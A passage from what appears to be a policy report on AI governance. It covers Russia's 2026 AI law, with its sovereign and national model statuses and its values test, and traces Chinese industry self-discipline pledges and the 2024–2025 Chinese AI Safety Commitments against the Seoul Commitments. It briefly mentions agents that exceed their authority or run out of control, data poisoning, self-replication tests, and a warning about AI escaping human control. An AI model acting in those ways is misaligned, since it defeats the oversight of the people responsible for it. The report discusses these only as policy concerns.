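Several companies and unnamed industry associations objected to the requirement to use only Russian data and Russian developers, according to SecurityLab's (2026) summary of a report by the business news outlet RBC. The companies were the state-controlled oil company Rosneft, the state-controlled electricity grid company Rosseti, the mobile operator MegaFon, and the online retailer Wildberries with its merger partner Russ. The objectors argued that all Russian systems relied on foreign components and open data sets, and that too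 little Russian text was freely available. They warned that the rules would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20–40% and halve the speed at which products reached the market. They had an interest in giving high estimates, but Russian systems do depend on foreign components.

The Presidential Council on civil legislation also found that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, report that government-related organisations criticised it as well. In their view, several interest groups seemed to have written parts of it independently, and the result gave officials wide powers without solving the industry's legal problems. Bad drafting may therefore be why some of the citizens'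 rights were dropped along with the rest of the draft.

The government retreated in two steps. By 21 May it had lifted the restrictions on training data, as *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports, but kept the trusted category. On 22 June a government commission considered a different bill, with 13 articles instead of 21 and "support" for AI in its title instead of "state regulation".

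The new text dropped provisions on trusted models, mandatory labelling, aid for data centres, and liability. It also left out a ban on cross-border AI, which had raised fears that Russia would block foreign models (ComNews, 2026). The government moved several disputed subjects, including liability, to later regulations, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

Parliament changed little in the bill. The Duma passed it in all three readings within two days, according to CNews (2026), finishing on 8 July. Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ.

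### Which models and companies the law covers

The law covers "large foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that can serve as a basis for other software and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It also covers models that foreign developers offer to users in Russia. It does not cover narrower systems, such as a website's recommendation algorithm.

Russia's threshold of one billion parameters is low, so it covers many small models and does not single out the most capable ones. At two bytes per parameter, a one-billion-parameter model takes up about two gigabytes and runs on a laptop, while one version of Sber's GigaChat has 702 billion parameters. The European Union instead counts the arithmetic operations used in training. Its guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign of a general-purpose model and presume a systemic risk above 10²⁵. By a common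 rule of thumb, training uses six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a one-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well below even the lower European figure.

Most of the law's substance concerns two statuses for which a developer can apply.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | One Russian company, at every stage | A Russian company that controls the model's essential characteristics |
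| Outside components | The developer must do the work itself | Allowed under an open-source licence, including foreign models |
| Reproducibility | The developer must be able to repeat the whole process, including training | Not required |
| Data | Processed and stored in Russian-owned data centres in Russia | Same |
| Values and legality | The model must pass an official check | Same |

A developer counts as Russian if more than half the votes belong to the state, a region, a municipality or a Russian citizen without a second nationality, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains. A foreign partner can still hold a minority stake. Yandex would have struggled to qualify in 2021, when it had a Dutch parent company, but government-approved investors have since bought the Russian business.

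The national category fits the way most Russian developers work. Kuteynikov and Popovets report that Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using weights from Qwen, a family of Chinese models, and that T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch but models its architecture on that of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. RBC's sources said that Sber's model fits the sovereign category and Yandex's fits the national one.

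### The values test

To gain either status, a model must conform to Russian law and to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, service to the fatherland and strong families, but also human rights and dignity. The law leaves the government to decide how to check that models conform.

The digital ministry is drafting the procedure with the FSB, the domestic security service, and FSTEC, the agency for technical security and export control. Kuteynikov and Popovets, citing the newspaper Vedomosti, describe how it would work:

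1. The developer discloses the model's architecture and its filtering mechanisms.
2. Accredited laboratories put questions to the model and try to get around its safeguards. They would use a benchmark based on the decree's list of values, which officials plan to develop with the industry.
3. The ministry makes the final decision.

As of early October 2026 the government had not adopted the procedure. The planned procedure resembles the red-teaming in a safety framework, with outside testers and access to the developer's technical details, and few voluntary commitments offer as much. But the testers would focus on a model's output about values, and nobody has published a similar plan for testing dangerous capabilities.

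### Benefits, duties and dates

Kuteynikov and Popovets call the arrangement a "bargain". Developers that meet the requirements may receive state support and help with exports in return. They may also be allowed to train models on data from government information systems, under rules agreed with the FSB. The government can restrict certain sectors to sovereign or national models, which could give a few companies a protected market.

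Developers also get a role in shaping AI policy. Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that the regulator and leading technology companies met in August 2026 at Digital Economy, an association whose founders include Sber and Yandex. They discussed proposals for the decrees that will implement the law, including the rules on updating models. Much of the law's practical effect will depend on those decrees, so companies still have a lot to gain by taking part.

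Developers of sovereign and national models may also train on protected works without the owner's consent if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly accessible. Denuo expects this use to be free of charge. The March draft would have made computer analysis of protected texts and data lawful in general, but the final law limits the permission to developers of sovereign and national models.

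The developer's duties in return are modest. It must take organisational and technical measures to make the model secure, set rules for operating it, and keep technical documentation good enough for others to assess its safety. Pepeliaev Group points out that these duties fall only on developers of sovereign and national models. A company that wants neither status can avoid them, so they are closer to the conditions of a subsidy than to general regulation. Such a company must still let users label generated audio and video. It must also tell them who owns the output and on what terms they may use it.

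The law takes effect in stages:

- On 1 September 2026 the general organisational provisions came into force.
- On 1 March 2027 the duties on developers, the copyright exemption and the rules on labelling follow.
- Until 1 September 2032 a sector that the government reserves for domestic models can keep using other models it already had in March 2027, provided the data stays in Russia.

The law provides for liability, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties, according to SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026). A draft decree would make the digital ministry the main regulator. For now the clearest sanction is the refusal of a status. RBC (2026) reported in late September that the law did not yet restrict developers, though experts saw possible future barriers.

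### From the 2021 code to the law

The March draft would have turned many of the ethics code's recommendations into duties. Few of them survived.

| Subject | Ethics code, 2021 | Draft, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers should take steps against intentional discrimination | Developers must remove features that could cause it | No specific duty |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Encouraged | Required unless obvious | No general duty; labels on generated content are optional |
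| Risk assessment | Encouraged | Developers must model risks and operators must test systems | Documentation for assessing safety, for sovereign and national models only |
| Security | Developers should share warnings about flaws | Operators must record incidents and suspend dangerous systems | Protective measures, for sovereign and national models only |
| Human accountability | People remain responsible for consequences | Human review, appeal and compensation | Left to existing law and later rules |
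| National priorities | Developers should take them into account | All-Russian development for favoured models | Detailed conditions on ownership, data and values |
| Threats from general AI | Cooperation among signatories; state control | No separate rule | No separate rule |

The law turns the code's promises on security and documentation into duties, but only for companies seeking a status. It leaves out the protections that mattered most to individuals. Its most detailed part corresponds to the code's vague "national priorities".

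The law does not directly address catastrophic risk. Its definition covers software that performs intellectual tasks at a level "comparable to or exceeding" human results, so lawmakers had very capable systems in mind, at least on paper. But the law does not require developers to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or mount a cyberattack, to set a danger threshold, or to withhold a model that crosses it.

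CNews reports that one of its aims is the security of the individual, society and the state, but the same clause also names technological independence. The duty to document a model could in principle cover dangerous capabilities, but Denuo reads it more narrowly, as a way to assess information security, which mainly concerns protecting systems and data.

The March draft came closer, since its duty to suspend a threatening system would have applied to a catastrophe as well as to smaller harms, and federal agencies would have collected information on incidents and forecast new threats. But it did not require tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It also excluded military and security uses, and the final law similarly leaves state security, policing and counterterrorism to separate rules, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government (2026).

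The gap may matter little for now, because Russian models are not at the frontier. Kuteynikov and Popovets place them well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards. But the law lets developers build a national model on foreign open weights, so a Russian developer could gain the abilities of a much stronger model without having to check them for danger.

### What the companies are known to have done

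The documented objections to the March draft came mainly from companies that use AI, rights holders and lawyers. SecurityLab's summary does not list Sber or Yandex among the objectors. The two companies may have objected through the unnamed industry associations or in private meetings with officials, but there is no public record that either asked for the June changes.

The two statuses closely fit Sber and Yandex, which may mean the law was written with them in mind. A simpler explanation is that Russia has few leading developers of large models. Kuteynikov and Popovets count only four, so almost any law supporting domestic models would have suited both companies.

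Critics still attacked the revised bill, among them Natalya Kasperskaya, whose security company InfoWatch was one of the first signatories of the ethics code. Business FM (2026) summarised critics' objections that the bill did not protect citizens' rights, left key terms undefined and could entrench the largest companies. Two days before the Duma's final vote, Vedomosti (2026) reported rights holders' warning to the authorities that free AI training on their content would give the technology giants a market advantage. The warning did not change the bill, which the Duma passed without amendments for the second reading.

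German Klimenko, who chairs the council of a digital economy development fund, denied that the law hands the market to Yandex and Sber. He told Business FM that large companies would get only critical infrastructure and that everyone else had got what they wanted. Critical infrastructure is a large exception because it includes banks, power grids and transport, where customers have money to spend and often cannot choose a foreign supplier.

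Evidence of the developers' influence on policy is stronger outside the fight over the March draft. The AI Alliance drafted the updated regulatory framework, which was discussed at parliament's upper house, the digital ministry and Digital Economy, according to Neznamov and colleagues. A developer with access to such open channels has less need to campaign publicly against a bill.

There is little evidence that the ethics code itself shielded companies from new duties. The known objections to the March draft concerned costs, data, copyright and poor drafting. No objector is on record as arguing that the code made new duties unnecessary, although that would have been the obvious way to use it. The government's older preference for light rules could also explain why it dropped the draft's duties. The idea that a code shielded companies fits finance better, because the supervisor there chose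 an advisory code and then reported that banks were following it.

The retreat mainly benefited businesses that use AI in services and social networks that carry synthetic content. Banks, telephone companies and online shops no longer have to prepare a way to serve customers without AI, which BGP Litigation had expected to be expensive. Large social networks, including VK, must provide a labelling function but need not search for unlabelled material. Developers are also free of the duties in the March draft, and those that accept the state's conditions on ownership and values gained privileges that the ethics code did not offer.

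## Earlier pledges by Chinese internet companies

China has a much longer record of voluntary codes than Russia. Chinese officials and companies call the practice "industry self-discipline" (*hangye zilü*). An industry association or state research institute brings companies together to sign a public pledge of good conduct, then usually administers it. Chinese internet companies have signed such pledges since 2002. One early signatory, Tencent, is now a major AI developer.

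Chinese self-discipline pledges often include promises to obey the law, whereas under the Seoul Commitments companies promised things that no law required of them. The Chinese government treats self-discipline as a complement to regulation. A May 2026 policy on AI agents, which are AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks themselves, calls for a governance system with "industry self-discipline and self-governance" alongside existing regulations and clear red lines (translation edited by Sinocism, a newsletter on China). The internet regulator, the planning commission and the industry ministry issued the policy, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026).

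### The internet pledge of 2002

The Internet Society of China, an industry body, launched its Public Pledge on Self-Discipline on 16 March 2002. AP's *China Internet Portals Sign Pact* reported more than 300 signatories. The society presents itself as self-regulatory, but the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, pointed to its close government ties in *New regulations require Internet companies to censor news* (2002). Those ties persist, as one of the society's vice-chairs in 2026, Zhao Zhiguo, is a former chief engineer of the industry ministry (Wang Xinyu and Zhang Han, 2026).

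Local officials helped to collect signatures. Tencent and 20 other internet companies in Guangdong province signed on 29 June 2002, at an event that the provincial communications regulator organised with the local internet society, according to Tencent (2002). Companies could presumably decline, but few would want to refuse their own regulator.

The Internet Society of China's *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002) has 31 articles. The most important concern content:

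- Companies that publish information online promised not to produce or spread material that "may jeopardize state security and disrupt social stability", or that was superstitious or obscene.
- They also promised to monitor what users posted, remove harmful material promptly and avoid linking to sites that contained it.
- Companies that connect people to the internet promised to inspect domestic and foreign websites and refuse access to those that spread harmful information.

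In other articles, signatories promised to keep users' information confidential and to use it only for the purposes they had told users about. They also promised to oppose hacking and to propose policies and laws to the government.

CPJ noted that Yahoo's China office signed, while nearly all the other signatories appeared to be based in China. Human Rights Watch's *Yahoo! Risks Abusing Rights in China* (2002) warned that the company risked complicity in rights abuses if it remained a signatory. The organisation had written to Yahoo's chief executive, Terry Semel, on 30 July and had received no answer by 9 August. A foreign company that removes a page can say that an official ordered it to, but that defence is weaker if the company has volunteered to look for such pages.

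Much of the pledge restated the law. Its article on content begins with a promise to follow the state's regulations on internet information services, and the article's list of harmful material includes anything that breaks laws and regulations. The pledge's practical instructions may have mattered more than its prohibitions, because a company that monitors its own users and blocks foreign sites does work that officials would otherwise have to do.

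The pledge did not prevent new rules either. CPJ reported the signings alongside new binding regulations that required internet companies to censor news. China Law & Practice's *Internet Publishing* (2002) described new publishing regulations as part of a push for both supervision and self-discipline.

The pledge's own penalties were mild. Any signatory could report another to the society, which could investigate and tell all the members its findings. If a violation had caused harm, the society could notify the other members or expel the offender. The procedure did not require the society to tell the public about a violation. A company could leave the pledge at any time. A signatory that objected to how the society applied the pledge could complain to the department in charge of the society.

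The 2002 pledge also let parts of the industry add their own agreements, and many more followed. In December 2003 the portals Sina, Sohu and Netease joined dozens of other news sites in promising to "voluntarily submit to government administration and public supervision", according to CECC, a US commission that monitors human rights in China. In its *Self-Discipline Convention for Internet Search Engine Services*, the Internet Society of China asked its members and the companies that had joined the 2002 pledge to safeguard the national interest. The society also ran a centre where the public could report illegal content. By its own account, the centre had received more than three million reports since 2004.

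### Thirty-four promises in one week

The pledges of April 2021 came after a record fine and a direct warning. They concerned competition, in particular a practice called "choose one from two", in which a platform forces merchants to sell through it and not through a rival. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, had raided Alibaba in December 2020. The rest happened within a week:

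1. On 10 April SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, as Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* recounts. The fine was 4% of the company's domestic revenue in 2019 and three times the previous Chinese antitrust record, according to the law firm Han Kun.
2. On 12 April financial regulators told Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, to correct unfair competition and other problems. The same day Shanghai's market regulator announced a fine on Sherpa's, a food delivery platform, for forcing restaurants to choose, as Freshfields' *"Choosing between two competing platforms" is in the spotlight* (2021) reports.
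3. On 13 April SAMR and the cyberspace and tax agencies summoned 34 platform companies. They gave the companies a month to examine themselves and stop illegal practices, and threatened "severe punishment" for any that continued, Caixin Global (2021) reported.
4. From 14 to 16 April SAMR published a pledge from every one of the 34 companies on its website, in three batches.

The first 12 companies included ByteDance, Baidu, JD.com and the delivery company Meituan, according to Bloomberg (2021). They promised to obey laws that already applied to them. Meituan said it would not make merchants "pick one of two" through "unreasonable means", so it could still argue that some means were reasonable.

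Clifford Chance's *Antitrust in China and across the region* (2021) describes such steps as "softer yet innovative" measures alongside formal enforcement. The regulator got 34 large companies to acknowledge their duties publicly without building a case against each one. Those acknowledgments also made it harder for the companies to claim later that they had misunderstood the law.

Signing a pledge did not protect Meituan from enforcement. SAMR opened a formal investigation of the company before the end of June and that October fined it 3.44 billion yuan, 3% of its 2020 domestic revenue, for exclusive dealing since 2018. The fine is weak evidence that Meituan broke its pledge, because much of that conduct came before it signed. But it shows that SAMR relied on competition law and did not treat the pledge as a settlement. Any improvement in the other companies' behaviour would also be hard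 to attribute to their pledges, since Alibaba's fine gave them enough reason to change.

The threat remained after the Chinese companies signed, because they still faced a law already in force and a regulator that had just used it. In the European industries that Héritier and Eckert studied, the threat had faded after signing.

### The AI industry's draft of 2019

In 2019 the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) released a draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline for comment. The alliance's secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. An English version of the draft appeared that June in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019). The pledge's stated purposes included setting basic principles and operational guides for developing and using AI, and building a "fair and orderly" environment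 for its development.

The alliance's members included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and several leading universities. New America's *Translation* called the draft one of the most prominent Chinese statements on AI ethics since the 2017 national AI plan, but said it was unclear whether all members would sign a final version. The draft did not commit any member to anything, so it is better evidence of what the alliance wanted to say about AI than of how companies behaved.

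The 2019 draft came four years before China's rules on public chatbots, so unlike the competition pledges, it was an attempt to set norms when there was little AI law to restate. The China AI Industry Alliance returned to the idea in December 2024 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which companies did sign. The commitments again use the language of industry self-regulation and describe such promises as "key to earning the trust of the global community".

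### Three pacts on AI agents

Between July and November 2026, Chinese industry bodies issued at least three self-discipline pacts on AI agents. Two committees of the Internet Society of China issued the July pact, on personal data, which was announced at a forum in Beijing on 9 July, according to a weekly digest from a national engineering research centre (2026). The first 31 companies to sign included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's cloud business Volcengine, TechNode reported.

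| | Personal data, July | Payments, August | Agents in general, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued by | Two committees of the Internet Society of China | Payment & Clearing Association of China | CAICT with Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and others, 20 organisations in all |
| State involvement | Officials from the industry ministry and SAMR attended the launch | The central bank guided the drafting | The pact carries out part of the May 2026 policy on agents |
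| Main promises | Control risks when agents collect, store and process personal data | Verify agents, limit what they may spend, and report to the association before launching agents that start payments themselves | Assess risks in advance, monitor agents, and cut them off when they behave abnormally |

The pact is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained it to the companies at the July launch, according to Leiphone (2026). The Leiphone report also included publicity for one signatory, the internet company Lianshang.

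Chinese law already requires much of this, including most controls on how companies collect and store data. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for handling personal data, to collect no more than they need, and to keep it secure. Serious violations carry fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue.

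The pact could still help with questions that the law leaves open for agents. The law places most duties on whoever decides why and how to process the data. If a user asks an agent to book a trip, the agent may read messages in one company's app, consult another company's model and pass a passport number to a third company. It isn't obvious which of them decided what. Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun described the same problem to Science and Technology Daily (2026) in November, saying that data now moves between models, tools, systems and users instead of staying inside a single application. A general promise to protect privacy would add nothing to the statute, but an agreement among the companies on who asks for consent and who keeps records would.

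Xinhua (2026) reported that some payment companies were already experimenting with agents while the industry lacked common rules. Under the payments pact, members of the payments association are to develop "know your agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers, and to agree with users on what an agent may do. Before launching a service in which agents start payments on their own, a member should also assess its security and ethics and arrange for human support and a rollback mechanism. Members may not use exclusive deals or forced bundling to limit users' choice, which repeats the concerns of 2021.

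Unlike the Bank of Russia's advisory code, the Chinese pact commits companies to report to an industry association before a product reaches customers, which lets the association ask questions first. Companies don't need the association's permission, but China's central bank guided the drafting and could later turn the pact into binding rules.

The November pact covers the widest range of risks. Kuai Keji (2026), a technology news site, presents it as a way to carry out the May policy's instruction to "strengthen industry self-discipline". Signatories promised to guard against agents that exceed their authority, leak private data or run out of control, and to share information about risks. CCTV (2026), the state broadcaster, reported that users are to keep the right to know, the right to choose and final control. The companies also said they would accept supervision from industry bodies and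 the public. Half of the eight measures are more about building a market for agents than about safety, including common infrastructure that lets different companies' agents find and work with one another.

### What the promises added to the law

Chinese self-discipline pledges have most often restated the law in areas where the government already had a firm view. This was true of most of the 2002 promises about content and all the reported 2021 promises about competition. A company that broke one of these promises also broke the law and risked a legal penalty. The harshest penalty under the 2002 pledge itself was expulsion.

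The pledges added most clearly to the law where it was general or the technology was new. In 2002 they added practical duties to monitor and block, which served the state's aims. The 2026 additions included checks on AI agents before launch, which could make a product safer even if no official asked about it. Companies have had little time to show whether they will carry out these checks.

By comparison, binding rules on AI had a visible effect within days of the July pact. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that new rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom agents in their chatbots Doubao and Qwen. The rules may not have been the only reason. Doubao called its shutdown a "product adjustment", and an industry observer cited in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) said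 the companies might also be cutting back on a business with poor commercial prospects.

None of these pledges did much to protect companies from regulation. New censorship rules accompanied the 2002 pledge, and SAMR later fined a 2021 signatory. The payments pact could prove an exception if the central bank treats it as a reason to delay binding rules. The state's influence on the pledges is much easier to document, since officials recruited signatories in Guangdong, decided when companies would pledge in 2021 and guided the payments pact. That influence could make an AI safety pledge credible if regulators wanted it kept. In 2021 regulators showed that they wanted the pledges kept by fining Alibaba before asking the other companies to make them.

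## China's AI Safety Commitments of 2024 and 2025

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and most of the country's other leading AI developers, endorsed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, called the text the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. A revised version followed in July 2025. Neither version includes the strictest part of the Seoul Commitments, a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

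### The convener and the signatories

The commitments came from the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which also produced the draft pledge of 2019. CAICT, an industry ministry institute that serves as the alliance's secretariat, drafted them, according to its *AI Safety Governance Research Report* (2026). CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. In 2025 the alliance added a strategic committee under Wang Jiangping, a former vice-minister of industry, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work.

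A state institute wrote the promises, and companies accepted them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises extra weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities.

The seventeen companies fall into five groups:

- Large technology companies: Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcengine.
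- Language-model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.
- Older AI companies: iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and 4Paradigm.
- Telephone companies: China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary, both state-owned.
- Computer security: 360.

The most notable absences were two start-ups, StepFun and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A month after the signing, Singer described Moonshot's new reasoning model, along with DeepSeek's, as a competitor to OpenAI's o1. The reason for their absence is unclear. StepFun was probably not indifferent to AI safety, since its co-founder Zhu Yibo later signed a scientists' statement calling for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour, which goes well beyond what the commitments require.

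Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025): the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026, so no others had joined by then. The list is far shorter than that of Russia's ethics code, but it covers a much larger share of the companies that develop important models.

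### The six promises

The text calls itself a "code of conduct", subject to the oversight of "all stakeholders", and sets out six commitments:

1. **Organisation.** The company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up a specialist team, and manages risk throughout a model's development and use. It sets "realistic" risk baselines and takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models.
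2. **Testing.** Specialist red teams test models before the company releases or updates them. For large models, priority goes to general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. **Data.** The company watches for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. It encrypts operational data, controls who can see it, and prevents models from revealing private information or business secrets.
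4. **Infrastructure.** The company monitors the hardware and software that run its AI, simulates break-ins to find weaknesses, and prepares a response to security incidents.
5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety measures and tells the public about each model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks.
6. **Research.** The company studies risks in new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and shares its findings.

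The third and fourth promises are fairly concrete, and a competent security auditor could check whether a company keeps them. The first is much vaguer. A risk baseline could be a limit on a dangerous capability or the share of forbidden answers that a chatbot may give. The word "realistic" does not narrow this down. The Chinese wording, which CAICT published beside the English in 2025, is closer to "in line with actual needs", and the company decides what those needs are. It does not have to publish the baseline or say what it will do if a model fails to meet it.

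The testing promise lists economic sectors but no dangers. A company could thoroughly check that a model gives reliable medical and legal answers without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The promise also overlaps with the security assessment that the 2023 rules already require for public chatbots, so it adds more for models that a company does not offer to the public.

Zhang and colleagues quote a stronger pledge, to "perform continuous testing throughout the model's lifecycle", with "alignment checks" among the tests. Neither phrase is in the alliance's English text, which contains a promise to test models before a release or update and a looser one to manage risk throughout the life cycle.

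None of the six promises sets a condition under which a company must stop developing or releasing a model. Suppose a red team finds that a new model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. The company should have a process for "risk identification and mitigation", and it should inform the public of potential risks. But it can release the model without breaking a promise, even if its safeguards fail. It could also publish the weights, provided it considers its safety measures "appropriate".

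### How the text compares with Seoul

According to Singer, the language of the two documents is similar, and in places identical, which suggests that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones. The Seoul drafters had approached Chinese companies before that summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Sixteen companies therefore made this kind of commitment for the first time when they signed the Chinese text.

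Besides the thresholds and the promise not to deploy, the Seoul signatories committed to internal and external red-teaming, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

| | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks over the model's whole life; use internal and external red teams | Red-team before each release or update; no mention of outside testers |
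| Risk thresholds | Define intolerable risk and explain the choice | Set "realistic" baselines; no duty to explain them |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, with exceptions for sensitive details | Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
| Promise not to deploy | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | None |

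The Chinese text resembles the Seoul text on red-teaming and transparency. It goes further on data and infrastructure security, and it mentions open-source releases specifically. But Seoul's central procedure is to set a limit and stop if a model would exceed it, and the Chinese text lacks the commitment to stop. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) therefore overstates the resemblance when it says the Chinese text "closely" mirrors Seoul's.

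Singer's explanation is that the Chinese government wanted AI to boost the economy and, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, was anxious not to appear to be overregulating. Red lines may have seemed too restrictive. The popularity of open weights in China may also have contributed, since a promise not to deploy a model could require an open-weight developer to cancel its release altogether.

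CAICT is familiar with stopping rules. Its 2026 report advises developers to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's policy of deploying only models at "medium" risk or below. Yet the same report describes the Seoul Commitments only as a promise to complete specified tests before release, omitting their stopping rule. A reader relying on that summary would think the Chinese companies had promised much the same thing.

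### The July 2025 version

The revised text appeared on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. The text's new sponsor was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese research institutions. Yu Xiaohui of CAICT led the launch, with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another of the industry ministry's institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five promises essentially unchanged, rewrites the sixth and adds a seventh.

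The new sixth promise is to strengthen the assessment of how people might abuse AI systems "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. They are right to be cautious, since the text does not mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks. The conveners had clearly thought about these dangers. According to Concordia AI, Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could be misused in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Including a sentence from his speech would have made the promise much more specific.

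The revision added a clause on misuse, but Concordia AI noticed that the references to agents and robots were gone. The revision also dropped the phrase "uncontrollable elements", the only reference in the 2024 commitments to the possibility that developers might lose control of an AI system. At the same conference, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control.

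The seventh promise concerns international cooperation. Signatories are to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and controlling risks. They are also to support public education and skills training, to help narrow the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not. Narrowing this gap is a regular theme of Chinese diplomacy, but working towards it would not necessarily make a developer's models safer.

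### What the companies disclosed

CAICT did more to follow up the 2024 commitments than the Russian alliance is known to have done with its code. It asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how their safety teams were structured and which data sets they used in safety evaluations. Concordia AI reported that CAICT encouraged companies to share their risk evaluation methods and pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks as references.

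The results appeared in July 2025 on a website that CAICT and the alliance set up for the purpose. According to CAICT's report, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices under the six original promises, covering areas such as safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response. The report does not name the 18 companies. If all of them were signatories, at least 13 of the original 17 must have taken part, because only five companies had joined since.

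The disclosures were thin, with only 43 practices on the site, when one from each company for each commitment would have made 108. Concordia AI described the entries as brief summaries of "common practices", so a single entry may stand for several companies. It found them "relatively generic", without details of what any individual company did. An outsider could learn from the site that Chinese developers use red teams, but not what a particular team tested for, how a model performed or whether the company changed its plans as a result.

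CAICT's report gives other examples of what signatories do, without saying whether they come from the disclosures:

- China Mobile issued an internal guide to AI security risks.
- Alibaba set compliance requirements for personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and looks for ways to break in.

All of this is useful, but it is mostly ordinary security and compliance work that a large technology company would need anyway, so it is weak evidence that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour.

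No one had checked the disclosures either. When CAICT launched the 2025 version, it said it would implement the promises through "testing and verification" as well as disclosure. Six months later, its report still described testing as something the industry could do in future to help ensure that disclosures were true. CAICT already runs safety tests on Chinese models, so it has the technical means. Its independence is less certain, since in the report it thanks four signatories, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for their guidance and support.

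### Did DeepSeek withdraw?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that some important companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. DeepSeek had become China's best-known AI developer that January, when it released its R1 reasoning model, so it would have been a serious retreat if the company had refused to renew a safety promise.

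A reader commented under the article that it was "highly misleading". The reader said the so-called second round was only the alliance's follow-up work plan, which companies had not signed yet because it set out future tasks. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had implemented the original promises, seven months after signing them.

The conveners' documents mostly support the objection. The 2025 text says that "members" of CnAISDA launched it, and none of CnAISDA's founding members is a commercial AI developer. CAICT's announcement does not list any companies that signed the new version, and its 2026 report attributes all 22 signatures to the December 2024 commitments. That total equals the original 17 plus the five newcomers, so DeepSeek was evidently still on the list, and there may have been no second list.

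The objection has weaknesses too. "Work plan" poorly describes a document of seven commitments, most of them copied from the text companies had signed. The claim that DeepSeek took part in the disclosures is plausible, because most signatories did, but CAICT's report does not confirm it. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and the ability to mount cyberattacks. Such testing suggests some interest in frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not publish the tests, which suggests little interest in disclosure.

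Zhang and colleagues write that the five newcomers signed the updated commitments, but CAICT counts them as signatories of the original version. If CAICT is right, it is unclear whether any company has formally promised to assess frontier misuse. CAICT said it would work with the "signatory companies" to implement the new version, so it presumably expects them to accept the additions. That expectation is weaker than a public promise, but it may be enough in China, where companies have good reason to cooperate with a ministry's institute.

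### CnAISDA's members, money and standing

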